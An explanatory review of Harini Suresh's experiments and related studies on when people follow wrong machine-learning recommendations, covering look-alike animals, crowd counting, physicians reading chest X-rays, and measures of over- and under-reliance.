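# Harini Suresh's research on misplaced human trust in machine learning predictions

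## What misplaced trust means and how these studies measure it

Harini Suresh is a computer scientist whose research includes how people use the output of machine learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from past data to make predictions about new cases. She completed her doctorate at MIT in 2023 with the thesis *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* and is now an assistant professor at Brown University. According to Harvard's biography of her, she works there mainly on participatory and community-controlled AI, building on long collaborations with journalists, activists and community organisations and looking for ways to give such groups control over the systems they use.

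Four studies that Suresh led or co-wrote between 2020 and 2023 examine how far people follow a recommendation and whether they notice when it is wrong. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar-looking animals apart and to judge which of two crowds was larger, sometimes with a machine learning model's answer on the screen. Susanne Gaube led two experiments, published in 2021 and 2023 with Suresh as second author, in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice available. Suresh was first author of a 2022 paper with Katie Lewis, John Guttag and Arvind Satyanarayan on an interface that shows physicians past heartbeats similar to the one they have to classify.

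In all four studies, someone receives a recommendation and then makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with diagnostic aids, judges with risk scores, and personnel departments with software that screens job applications. Following every recommendation makes a person exactly as accurate as the system, while ignoring them all leaves their accuracy unchanged. To do better than either, they have to use the system where their own judgment is weak and overrule it where it is wrong. When people fail at this, a system that performed well in testing can still do damage, so Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, include deployment, where people use and interpret a system's output, among their sources of harm.

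### Following too much and following too little

Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, connect these errors to 1990s research on automation, which called them misuse and disuse. Both errors reduce accuracy, and correcting one can easily worsen the other. For example, a warning that makes people doubt every recommendation will reduce over-reliance, but it will also lead them to reject good advice.

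Psychologists of judgement had earlier worried about under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five experiments. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. Some had first seen the model's forecasts and the true outcomes, while others knew nothing of its record. The model forecast more accurately than the people in all five experiments, and in the airline task the human errors were nearly twice as large. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not.

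Even most people who saw the model outperform the human reacted this way, although in one of the four experiments that allow this comparison, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing a human make mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, named the opposite tendency. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. In one experiment 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or a group of other people had put it at 163 pounds, and guessed again. For each participant the team calculated

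weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

so that 0 stands for ignoring the advice and 1 for adopting it outright. The average was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and lost accuracy by it.

The two findings are mostly compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the aversion paper turned away from the model after seeing it err, though other researchers often cite the paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. Participants who had seen neither the model's forecasts nor the human's chose the model more often than the human. Preferences also depend on how researchers pose the choice. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly when they simply had to pick a human or an algorithm across a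 range of settings.

Neither tendency shows whether people can spot a particular bad recommendation. The advice in both lines of work was good, so people generally gained by following it, but half of the recommendations in the 2020 experiment were wrong. Suresh and colleagues also deliberately kept participants from seeing whether the model was right, reasoning that users of real systems rarely find out straight away. Their participants were therefore more like the people who guessed weights from a photograph than those who had seen a model err, which makes over-reliance the more likely mistake.

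### Why agreement, and what it leaves out

Trust is usually defined as an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and uses "reliance" to mean whether people act on that party's advice. Trust and reliance do not always match. A hurried doctor may follow a tool she does not much trust because checking takes time, while a doctor who thinks highly of the same tool may overrule it on a case he knows well.

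*Misplaced Trust* measures trust by the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's recommendation. Suresh and colleagues wrote that asking participants how much they trust the model gives insight into emotions such as fear or bias, but they preferred the agreement rate because it measures more directly what people do. In the paper, "trusting" a recommendation therefore means giving the same answer, and "misplaced trust" is what most researchers now call over-reliance.

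Later evidence supports measuring whether people follow advice rather than relying on questionnaires. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice. The scores are related to behavior, but they account for only about 18% of the variation in it, so they would be a poor way to identify who follows advice.

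Measuring agreement also has a limitation: it doesn't show whether people accepted the correct recommendations and rejected the wrong ones. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions that have two possible answers. Each sees a recommendation for every question, and 80 of the recommendations are correct. Ana and Ben each agree with 80 recommendations and reject 20.

| | Ana | Ben |
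|---|---|---|
| Accepts right recommendations (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Rejects right recommendations (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
| Accepts wrong recommendations (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects wrong recommendations (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct final answers | 92 | 68 |

The system would have scored 80 by itself. Ana does better than that, and Ben does worse. Ben also shows no ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. He rejects a fifth of each, as he would on average if he chose his rejections at random. Most of the recommendations he rejects are right only because most of the system's recommendations are right.

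The way out is to calculate agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations. Let *c* be the share of recommendations that are right, *r* the agreement rate on those, and *w* the agreement rate on the wrong ones. With two possible answers,

agreement = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *w*

accuracy = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *w*)

Following more wrong advice raises agreement and lowers accuracy, so a high overall agreement rate can reflect either good or poor judgment. Over-reliance is *w*, the rate at which people follow wrong advice. Under-reliance is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the rate at which they follow correct advice. Suresh and colleagues report these rates separately as well as the overall rate, and the paper's conclusions depend mostly on the separate rates.

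A single score can mislead, even one designed to measure good judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

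Someone may match a wrong recommendation because it swayed her, or because she would have made the same mistake alone. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement does not distinguish these cases. Measuring separate rates does not solve this problem. In the 2020 experiment, participants "agreed" with the model about half the time (50.7% for animals and 50.4% for crowds) even on questions where the team had hidden the model's answer.

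That figure follows from the design, in which half of the hidden recommendations were wrong. If the questions with right and wrong recommendations are equally hard, a person whose unaided accuracy is *u* will match the right recommendations at a rate of *u* and the wrong ones at a rate of 1 − *u*, which averages to 50% for any *u*. An agreement rate of 80% in this experiment would therefore represent at most 30 percentage points of influence above the 50% baseline.

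Suresh and colleagues had a baseline because the same people answered some questions with a recommendation and others without one. The comparison shows how much recommendations changed answers on average, but not which answers they changed. To identify those answers, researchers have to ask each question twice, once before showing the recommendation and once after. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions a person switched to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the two disagreed at first. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which ask twice.

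Researchers who ask people for an answer both before and after showing them a recommendation still disagree on definitions. The first answer, the recommendation and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns, and Raees and Papangelis show that researchers label them differently. For example, the traditional scheme counts it as over-reliance when someone starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. A scheme from 2023 excludes this case because it counts only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. The newer rule seems fairer, since the advice may have changed nothing. But asking for a first answer makes people think a case through before they see the recommendation, which many would not do at work and which may make them harder to mislead. The one-step design of the 2020 experiment avoids that problem but provides less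 information about each decision.

All these measures need a clear recommendation and a known right answer. They suit the 2020 experiment, in which the model picked one of two answers and the team knew which was correct. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the measures don't work in conversations with language models, where a user may accept one sentence of a reply and discard the next.

### Expertise in what?

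Expertise, which might be expected to help people catch wrong recommendations, includes several kinds of skill. Suresh and colleagues tested participants with 11 questions on mathematics and logic and another 11 on machine learning, and scored the two sets separately. They were right not to rely on self-ratings, because those of participants who scored low in machine learning were spread almost evenly from "no knowledge" to "expert".

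Task expertise is skill at the job itself, as distinct from knowledge of machine learning. Knowing how a neural network learns does not help anyone tell a leopard from a jaguar, and the groups in the 2020 experiment did not differ significantly in unaided accuracy. The X-ray experiments vary task expertise instead, by comparing radiologists with physicians from other specialties. Participants with a professional stake in the task are rare in this field. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers.

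*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) offers a more general way to draw such distinctions. Suresh wrote the paper with Steven Gomez, Kevin Nam and Satyanarayan, and it became the third chapter of her thesis. They object to placing users of machine learning on a line from novice to expert, because it obscures what a person is expert in and leaves out what people learn through practice. They cite interviews with medical practitioners who wanted a primer on AI but already understood, from other clinical technologies, that a model's output would not be perfect. These practitioners would rank near the bottom on a scale of machine learning expertise, even though they understood what over-reliant users miss.

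The framework replaces the novice–expert scale with a grid. One axis lists three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long schooling, instrumental knowledge is the practised ability to apply theory with tools, and personal knowledge consists of lived experience and values. The other axis lists the contexts in which people hold that knowledge, which are machine learning, the data domain (the field the data come from, such as medicine or law) and the milieu (the physical and social surroundings in which someone uses the system). A radiologist has formal and instrumental knowledge of the data domain and perhaps none of machine learning. A patient who has lived with an illness for years has personal knowledge of that same domain but would count as a novice on a novice–expert scale.

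The team checked the grid by applying it to 58 papers on interpretability, the effort to make models understandable to people. At least two authors coded each paper. Every cell appeared in more than one paper, but the counts varied widely. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning came up in 23 papers, formal knowledge of the milieu in 4 and personal knowledge of machine learning in 2. The team also catalogued what users need to do. Only 5 of the 58 papers discussed assessing whether a given prediction is reliable, which people must do to reject wrong predictions and avoid misplaced trust.

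This test was modest because the people who built the grid also did the coding, and covering much of the literature does not show that a person's place in the grid predicts how often they follow a wrong recommendation. The categories may also be too coarse to predict this. The framework treats the mathematics behind models as part of formal machine learning knowledge, but the 2020 experiment scored mathematics and logic separately from machine learning, so it could examine which of them helps a person more when the recommendation is wrong.

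## The 2020 experiment with crowds and look-alike animals

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi wanted to see whether people catch wrong recommendations, so they needed tasks that most adults can attempt but few find easy. In the animal task, each photograph showed one animal from a look-alike pair: leopard or jaguar, wild boar or hog, beaver or marmot, bullfrog or tailed frog. In the crowd task, participants picked the more crowded of two photographs. These photographs came from squares in Venice, streets in Shanghai and two web collections.

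The recommendations came from two real models, an image classifier that named the animal and a second neural network that estimated the number of people in each crowd. Depending on the pair of animals, the classifier was right on between 72% and almost 90% of test images. The crowd model picked the more crowded photograph in 72% to 93% of test pairs. Suresh and colleagues selected the questions by hand to make half of the recommendations wrong, so participants saw far more errors than the models normally made.

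Each participant answered 32 questions in eight blocks of four, after seeing three solved examples at the start of each block. Each task had four blocks, one for each condition, and the conditions came in random order. Participants saw no recommendations in one block and only recommendations in another. A third block added four short videos that they could watch or skip, and in the fourth they had to watch all the videos before answering. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on that kind of image, and its output for the current question (a probability for each animal, or a head count for each photograph).

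Every block had two right recommendations and two wrong ones. One wrong one looked ordinary, and the other was an abnormal error, meaning it came with a warning sign. In the crowd task, the sign was a dark, blurry or otherwise flawed photograph, which everyone could see. In the animal task, it was a pair of very low, nearly equal probabilities, which appeared only in the video about the prediction.

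The 175 participants came from email lists, Reddit and Facebook groups, and 82% of them had at least a four-year degree. Each received a $10 gift card, and some won more in a random draw. The team paid nothing extra for correct answers because it worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up the images.

Participants also took the 22-question test of machine learning knowledge. No validated test existed, so the team wrote its own and set the group boundaries after seeing the scores.

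| Mathematics and logic | Machine learning | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 59 |
| Low | Medium | 33 |
| High | Low | 33 |
| High | Medium | 31 |
| High | High | 19 |

Among the people who had rated themselves "expert", low scorers in machine learning outnumbered both the medium and the high scorers.

### How far people followed the models

Recommendations changed answers a great deal in both tasks.

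| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Agreement with hidden recommendations | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Agreement with visible recommendations | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy when the recommendation was right | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy when the recommendation was wrong | 21.9% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary errors rejected | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Abnormal errors rejected | 28.4% | 40.6% |

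A wrong recommendation cut accuracy by about 36 percentage points in each task, compared with similar questions that people answered without help. So in at least about 36 of every 100 such cases, someone who would have answered correctly alone gave the wrong answer. This is the paper's most secure result, because the conditions were assigned at random and the drop is far too large to be chance.

*Misplaced Trust* describes participants as going against their intuition on tasks they mostly get right. That fits the crowd task better than the animal task, where people scored only 58.7% and guessing would score 50%. Someone who can barely tell a beaver from a marmot has little intuition to go against when accepting a model's answer.

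People rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones (28.7% against 9.5%). Suresh and colleagues found some promise in this, but it is weak evidence that people were noticing errors, because anyone with a little skill at the task would disagree with wrong recommendations more often even without seeing them. When the animal recommendations were hidden, participants' answers matched the right ones 59.4% of the time and the wrong ones 42% of the time, a gap of about 17 points. When the recommendations were shown, the gap was about 13 points. For crowds, it shrank from 44 points to 26.

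### Expertise and the videos

All five groups agreed with the models more when they could see the recommendations. Wrong recommendations also lowered accuracy in every group, but for the 19 people who scored high in both subjects, the drop was statistically clear only when the videos were compulsory. These 19 answered more accurately than three of the other four groups when the recommendation was wrong. With so few people, real effects could have gone undetected, so the results don't show that experts are immune to wrong recommendations.

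The paper's suggestion that mathematics and logic may matter as much as machine learning has weaker support. Among people with medium machine learning scores, those strong in mathematics resisted wrong recommendations better than those weak in it when they had to watch the videos, but the two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only the recommendation. Moving from low to medium machine learning knowledge made no significant difference at either level of mathematics. Everyone with high machine learning scores also had high mathematics scores, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two among the most expert participants. High scorers in mathematics may also have been more careful or more practised at tests.

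*Misplaced Trust* reports that all four kinds of information, including the videos, increased trust. Compared with the recommendation alone, compulsory videos raised agreement by 3.7 points for animals and 8 points for crowds, but only the increase for crowds was statistically significant. Optional videos raised agreement by less than 3 points in either task, which could be due to chance.

Suresh and colleagues also compared answers by which videos people had watched. For each of the four videos, people who had watched it agreed significantly more with ordinary errors. Agreement with correct recommendations was significantly higher only for the videos on accuracy and on the prediction, and agreement with abnormal errors was not significantly higher for any video. These comparisons are weaker evidence than those between randomly assigned groups, because people with optional videos chose whether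 to watch them. Someone unsure of an answer may be more likely both to open a video and to follow the model.

The prediction video should have helped most with abnormal animal errors, since the warning appeared nowhere else. After watching it, the three groups with high mathematics scores rejected these errors more often, and the two with low scores rejected them less often. But only two of the ten comparisons across both tasks were significant, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The video on accuracy also had no visible effect of the intended kind, as people did not follow a model more when its stated accuracy was higher.

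Earlier experiments had similar results. According to Suresh and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were less able to correct a model's bad prediction when they could see its variables and weights, and Lai and Tan found that extra information raised agreement even when it was fake. In a similar recent result from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a richer interface raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, but that drop could be due to chance.

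### How accurate a model must be to help

Half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, so the aid made people worse overall. Averaging the two accuracy figures for each task gives 56.3% for animals, against 58.7% unaided, and 62.9% for crowds, against 71.9%. A better model would have helped. Suresh and colleagues did not calculate how much better it would have to be, but their figures make this easy. With *c* again as the share of right recommendations, and people following at the observed rates, the aid breaks even on animals when

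*c* × 0.907 + (1 − *c*) × 0.219 = 0.587

which gives *c* = 0.535. The same sum for crowds gives 0.664. Above about 54% and 66% respectively, people do better with the recommendations than without them. The threshold is higher for crowds because people were better at that task to begin with and so had more to lose.

Both models were at least 72% accurate on every type of image in testing. With a model that was 72% accurate, people would score about 71% on animals and 75% on crowds, and the crowd score is higher than either the person or the model would get alone. With a model that was 93% accurate, people would score only about 87% on crowds, because most of the advice they rejected would be correct.

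The calculation assumes that people would follow a model just as often if it made fewer mistakes, and that half of its errors would still be abnormal. People who learned the outcomes over months of use would probably adjust how often they followed it. Even so, the behavior that looks alarming in the experiment would mostly have helped people if the models had been as accurate as they normally are.

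### When is following a wrong answer a mistake?

Suppose a participant who gets 59% of the animals right has just watched a video putting the model's accuracy at 80%. Her best policy is to accept the model's answer unless something about the case suggests it is wrong. If that answer is one of the hand-picked errors, the experiment counts her acceptance as misplaced trust.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance, because it judges the decision by how things turned out. In the paper's example, a model predicts that two loan applicants with identical details will both repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, relying on the model was appropriate for the first applicant but not the second, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people should follow the model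 whenever they can expect it to do better than they would.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how the researchers would score it. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flawed decisions, only 10 met this requirement in at least one condition, and 14 paid participants a flat rate regardless of their answers. The apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues met the requirement in only some conditions.

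The 2020 experiment was not in Hullman and colleagues' sample, but it has the same problems. Participants' pay did not depend on their accuracy. The video about the model's accuracy gave figures between 72% and 93%, but the model was right on only half of the questions participants saw, which is the kind of mismatch Hullman and colleagues criticise.

None of this undermines the 36-point drop. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can show that advice changes decisions, whether or not anyone decided badly. But the objections do cast doubt on the paper's stronger conclusion that people trust recommendations "when they should not". For ordinary errors, many participants had little reason to doubt the model. The conclusion is fairer for abnormal animal errors, where two nearly equal probabilities mean that the model can hardly tell the animals apart. Even a slightly informed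 person should then rely on her own judgment. However, the 28.4% rejection rate includes people who saw no video and so had no such warning. In the crowd task everyone could see the warning, but a dark photograph also makes counting harder for people.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure what goes wrong. They define reliance in much the same way as the switch fraction, as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model. They then compare four scores:

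- *baseline*: the result of always following the model or always following the person, whichever is higher
- *best*: the expected result of choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available information perfectly
- *constrained*: the best result possible for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the participant did
- *actual*: what the participant scored

From these they calculate

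reliance loss = (best − constrained) / (best − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained − actual) / (best − baseline)

Suppose a person and a model disagree on ten two-choice questions, the model is right on six, and the screen shows enough information to tell which six. Always following the model would score 6, which is the baseline, and the best possible score is 10. The person follows the model on eight questions, five of them correctly, and is right on one of the two where she overrules it, so she scores 6. If she had still followed it eight times but chosen the best eight questions, she would have scored 8. Of the four points she loses, two come from following the model too often and two from following it on the wrong questions.

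Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments this way. In one, on law school admission questions, the original team had blamed over-reliance. People followed the model too often, but this caused little of their loss, which came mostly from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that their judgment could add almost nothing. In the third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, asking people to answer before they saw the recommendation reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

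The framework requires participants' initial answers, which the one-step design of 2020 did not collect. It also sets a demanding standard, since its ideal decision-maker knows how often each party is right in each kind of case. Guo and colleagues add that the two losses are hard to treat separately because a change that reduces one will probably affect the other.

Raees and Papangelis still use the outcome-graded standard, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies a narrower version that counts over-reliance only when someone's first answer was correct. Judging by outcomes is also useful in practice. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know how many of the tool's errors will reach patients, even if no doctor could have caught them.

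### AI literacy and stated confidence

General warnings about AI may not help much if the larger problem is telling good advice from bad. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one such warning on final-year high school students. They randomly assigned some to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this rate. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, the text did lead students to reject more of the correct recommendations.

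A longer and more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they practised checking a chatbot's answers and revising their own questions. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out important details and so tended to produce poor answers. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

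The practice may explain why the workshop worked when a text did not, but the two results are only loosely comparable. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. They also measured how pupils handled vague questions more directly than whether they copied wrong answers. Pupils' questionnaire answers about AI did not reliably predict their behavior, and self-ratings had been a poor guide in 2020 too. Knowing more about AI may inflate confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate people overestimated their results with ChatGPT more than novices did.

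A model's stated confidence should be more useful than general education because it concerns the particular answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 US adults who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw its uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

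None of the three displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups. The displays did not significantly change how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, but word shading raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw only the answers agreed with 51.7% of the wrong ones, while those who saw word shading agreed with 57.3%. People who saw scores for each step opened the model's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no display, and searched the web less.

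Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may be partly to blame, since language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. In the abnormal animal errors of 2020, the model's confidence was visibly low, but most people still followed its predictions. Better scores may therefore not be enough if people do not know how to use them. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly think published test results need to be translated into plain summaries of how a system is likely to perform, because an accuracy figure alone means little to most users.

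Outside experiments, people may ignore correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT on quiz problems, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrong in 14.6% of attempts, and followed an incorrect one in about 4%. But these are shares of all attempts, so if ChatGPT was rarely wrong, students could have accepted nearly every incorrect suggestion and still produced the lower figure.

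## Two experiments with physicians reading chest X-rays

Physicians have training that the students and volunteers in these experiments lacked, so they might be better at catching wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians, all practising in the United States or Canada. Internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do.

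Every physician reviewed the same eight patients online. For each patient, they saw a short clinical history, the X-ray, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct for six patients and wrong for the other two, who were chosen at random. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible supporting findings.

Human experts wrote all the advice, but the team told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The team described both advisers as having a record on par with experts in the field. Only the label differed, so the team could isolate its effect.

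The physicians rated the advice on four seven-point questions about agreement, usefulness, trust and future use. They then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or rejected it and gave their own. The invitation estimated that the whole study would take 10 to 15 minutes, which is less than two minutes per patient. The only reward was entry in a prize draw.

### Rating advice and following it

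Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI. The other physicians showed no significant difference. But the label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, so the radiologists expressed a kind of algorithm aversion without acting on it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the radiologists may have answered as they thought they should.

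Physicians did rate wrong advice lower than correct advice, radiologists by about one point and the other physicians by 0.4 points. Both groups were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so some physicians probably accepted advice they doubted.

Physicians' accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on its label. Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 37.5 points more accurate. By this measure, the two groups look about equally vulnerable to wrong advice. The paper also gives the share of physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses and the share who rejected both, which is enough to calculate the separate agreement rates.

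| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct diagnoses (*r*) | about 90% | about 75% |
| Accepted wrong diagnoses (*w*) | about 50% | about 62% |
| Difference (*r* − *w*) | 41 points | 13 points |

Radiologists were much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, accepting more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. The drop in accuracy doesn't show this because it equals *r* − (1 − *w*), or *r* + *w* − 1, where *r* and *w* are the shares of correct and wrong advice accepted. Accepting more of either kind increases the drop, so the two differences nearly cancelled out.

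Physicians in the study always received advice. The 40-point gap is therefore between wrong and correct advice, whereas the 36-point loss among lay people in 2020 was between wrong advice and none. Gaube and colleagues defend this design by arguing that physicians can already ask colleagues for advice, and that checking a proposed diagnosis is a different task from making one. This is a good reason to compare an AI label with a human one, but the study doesn't show how many physicians would have made the same mistakes without advice.

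The scoring also counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the physician's alternative was wrong. Physicians' true accuracy with wrong advice may therefore have been lower than the 50% and 38% that the scoring implies, but the rates at which they accepted wrong advice are unaffected.

Physicians diagnosed all eight patients less accurately when the advice was wrong. The drop in accuracy was especially large in two cases that tested known blind spots on X-rays, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A physician who doesn't know to check those areas may find nothing that contradicts the advice.

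### Are some physicians especially susceptible?

Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues call those who accepted both "susceptible" and conclude that physicians vary widely in susceptibility. None of the traits they measured, including years of practice and attitudes to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

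The radiologists may have differed little in how likely they were to accept a wrong diagnosis, which would leave little to predict. If each had the same 49.6% chance of accepting any wrong diagnosis, the group's average rate, then 24.6% (0.496 × 0.496) would accept both wrong diagnoses by chance alone. The same calculation gives the other expected shares.

| | Radiologists, observed | Radiologists, by chance | Others, observed | Others, by chance |
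|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.7% |
| Accepted one | 44.2% | 50.0% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 25.4% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

The observed shares at the two extremes are only about three percentage points above what chance would produce. A chi-square test gives p-values of about 0.17 for radiologists and 0.15 for the other physicians, so neither group differs significantly from a group of equally susceptible people.

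Physicians may still differ in susceptibility. Both groups depart from chance in the direction we would expect if some people were more susceptible, and two wrong cases per person are too few to detect moderate differences. But we can't tell from the data which individuals are susceptible. If a hospital gave extra training to everyone who failed such a test, many of them would be no more susceptible than their colleagues.

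### Arrows on the X-ray

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested whether physicians do better when the advice shows where to look. They recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency physicians and reused the eight patients and the two labels. This time all the advice was correct. Each physician saw four randomly selected X-rays with arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis, and four without arrows. The team dropped two patients from the analysis, one because the X-ray was normal, with nothing to point at, and the other because a technical fault had removed the arrows.

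Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). Non-radiologists reached 86.8% accuracy when the advice had arrows and was labeled as coming from an AI. This was close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached when the advice had no arrows and was labeled as coming from a colleague.

The paper's title describes a benefit for non-radiologists, but the evidence that they gained more than radiologists is weak. The two effects differ by only about two points, and the main regression did not test whether arrows helped one group more than the other. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and the team recruited fewer than the planned 128 people per group, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

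Accuracy in this study was the same as agreement with the advice. All the advice was correct, so the team counted accepting it as an accurate diagnosis and rejecting it as an inaccurate one. A physician who accepted all eight diagnoses without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the abnormality, or they may only have made the advice more persuasive. To distinguish between these explanations, the experiment would have needed some wrong advice, with arrows pointing to misleading areas.

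Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice to test an ideal scenario in which advice almost never fails. They also worried that, with only eight patients, a few errors would make the adviser look incompetent and lead participants to dismiss its advice more often. They argue that these physicians would have followed wrong advice too, because they accepted correct advice without arrows about as often as the physicians in the first study (p = 0.09). That inference is weak, since two groups can accept correct advice equally often and still differ in how often they reject wrong advice.

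Radiologists may have thought better of the AI because it made no errors. They no longer rated AI advice lower than human advice. For correct advice without arrows, the average rating under the AI label was 5.28, compared with 4.96 in 2021, while ratings under the human label barely changed (5.26 and 5.28). Gaube and colleagues see the same effect as in earlier research on algorithm aversion, but the ratings come from separate samples recruited two years apart.

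### Later experiments with wrong AI advice

In several newer experiments, clinicians received wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of them, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate a model's output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

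Physicians who received only correct suggestions gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong ones. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. As in the 2021 X-ray study, the comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may reflect the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The training did not remove the problem, and without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

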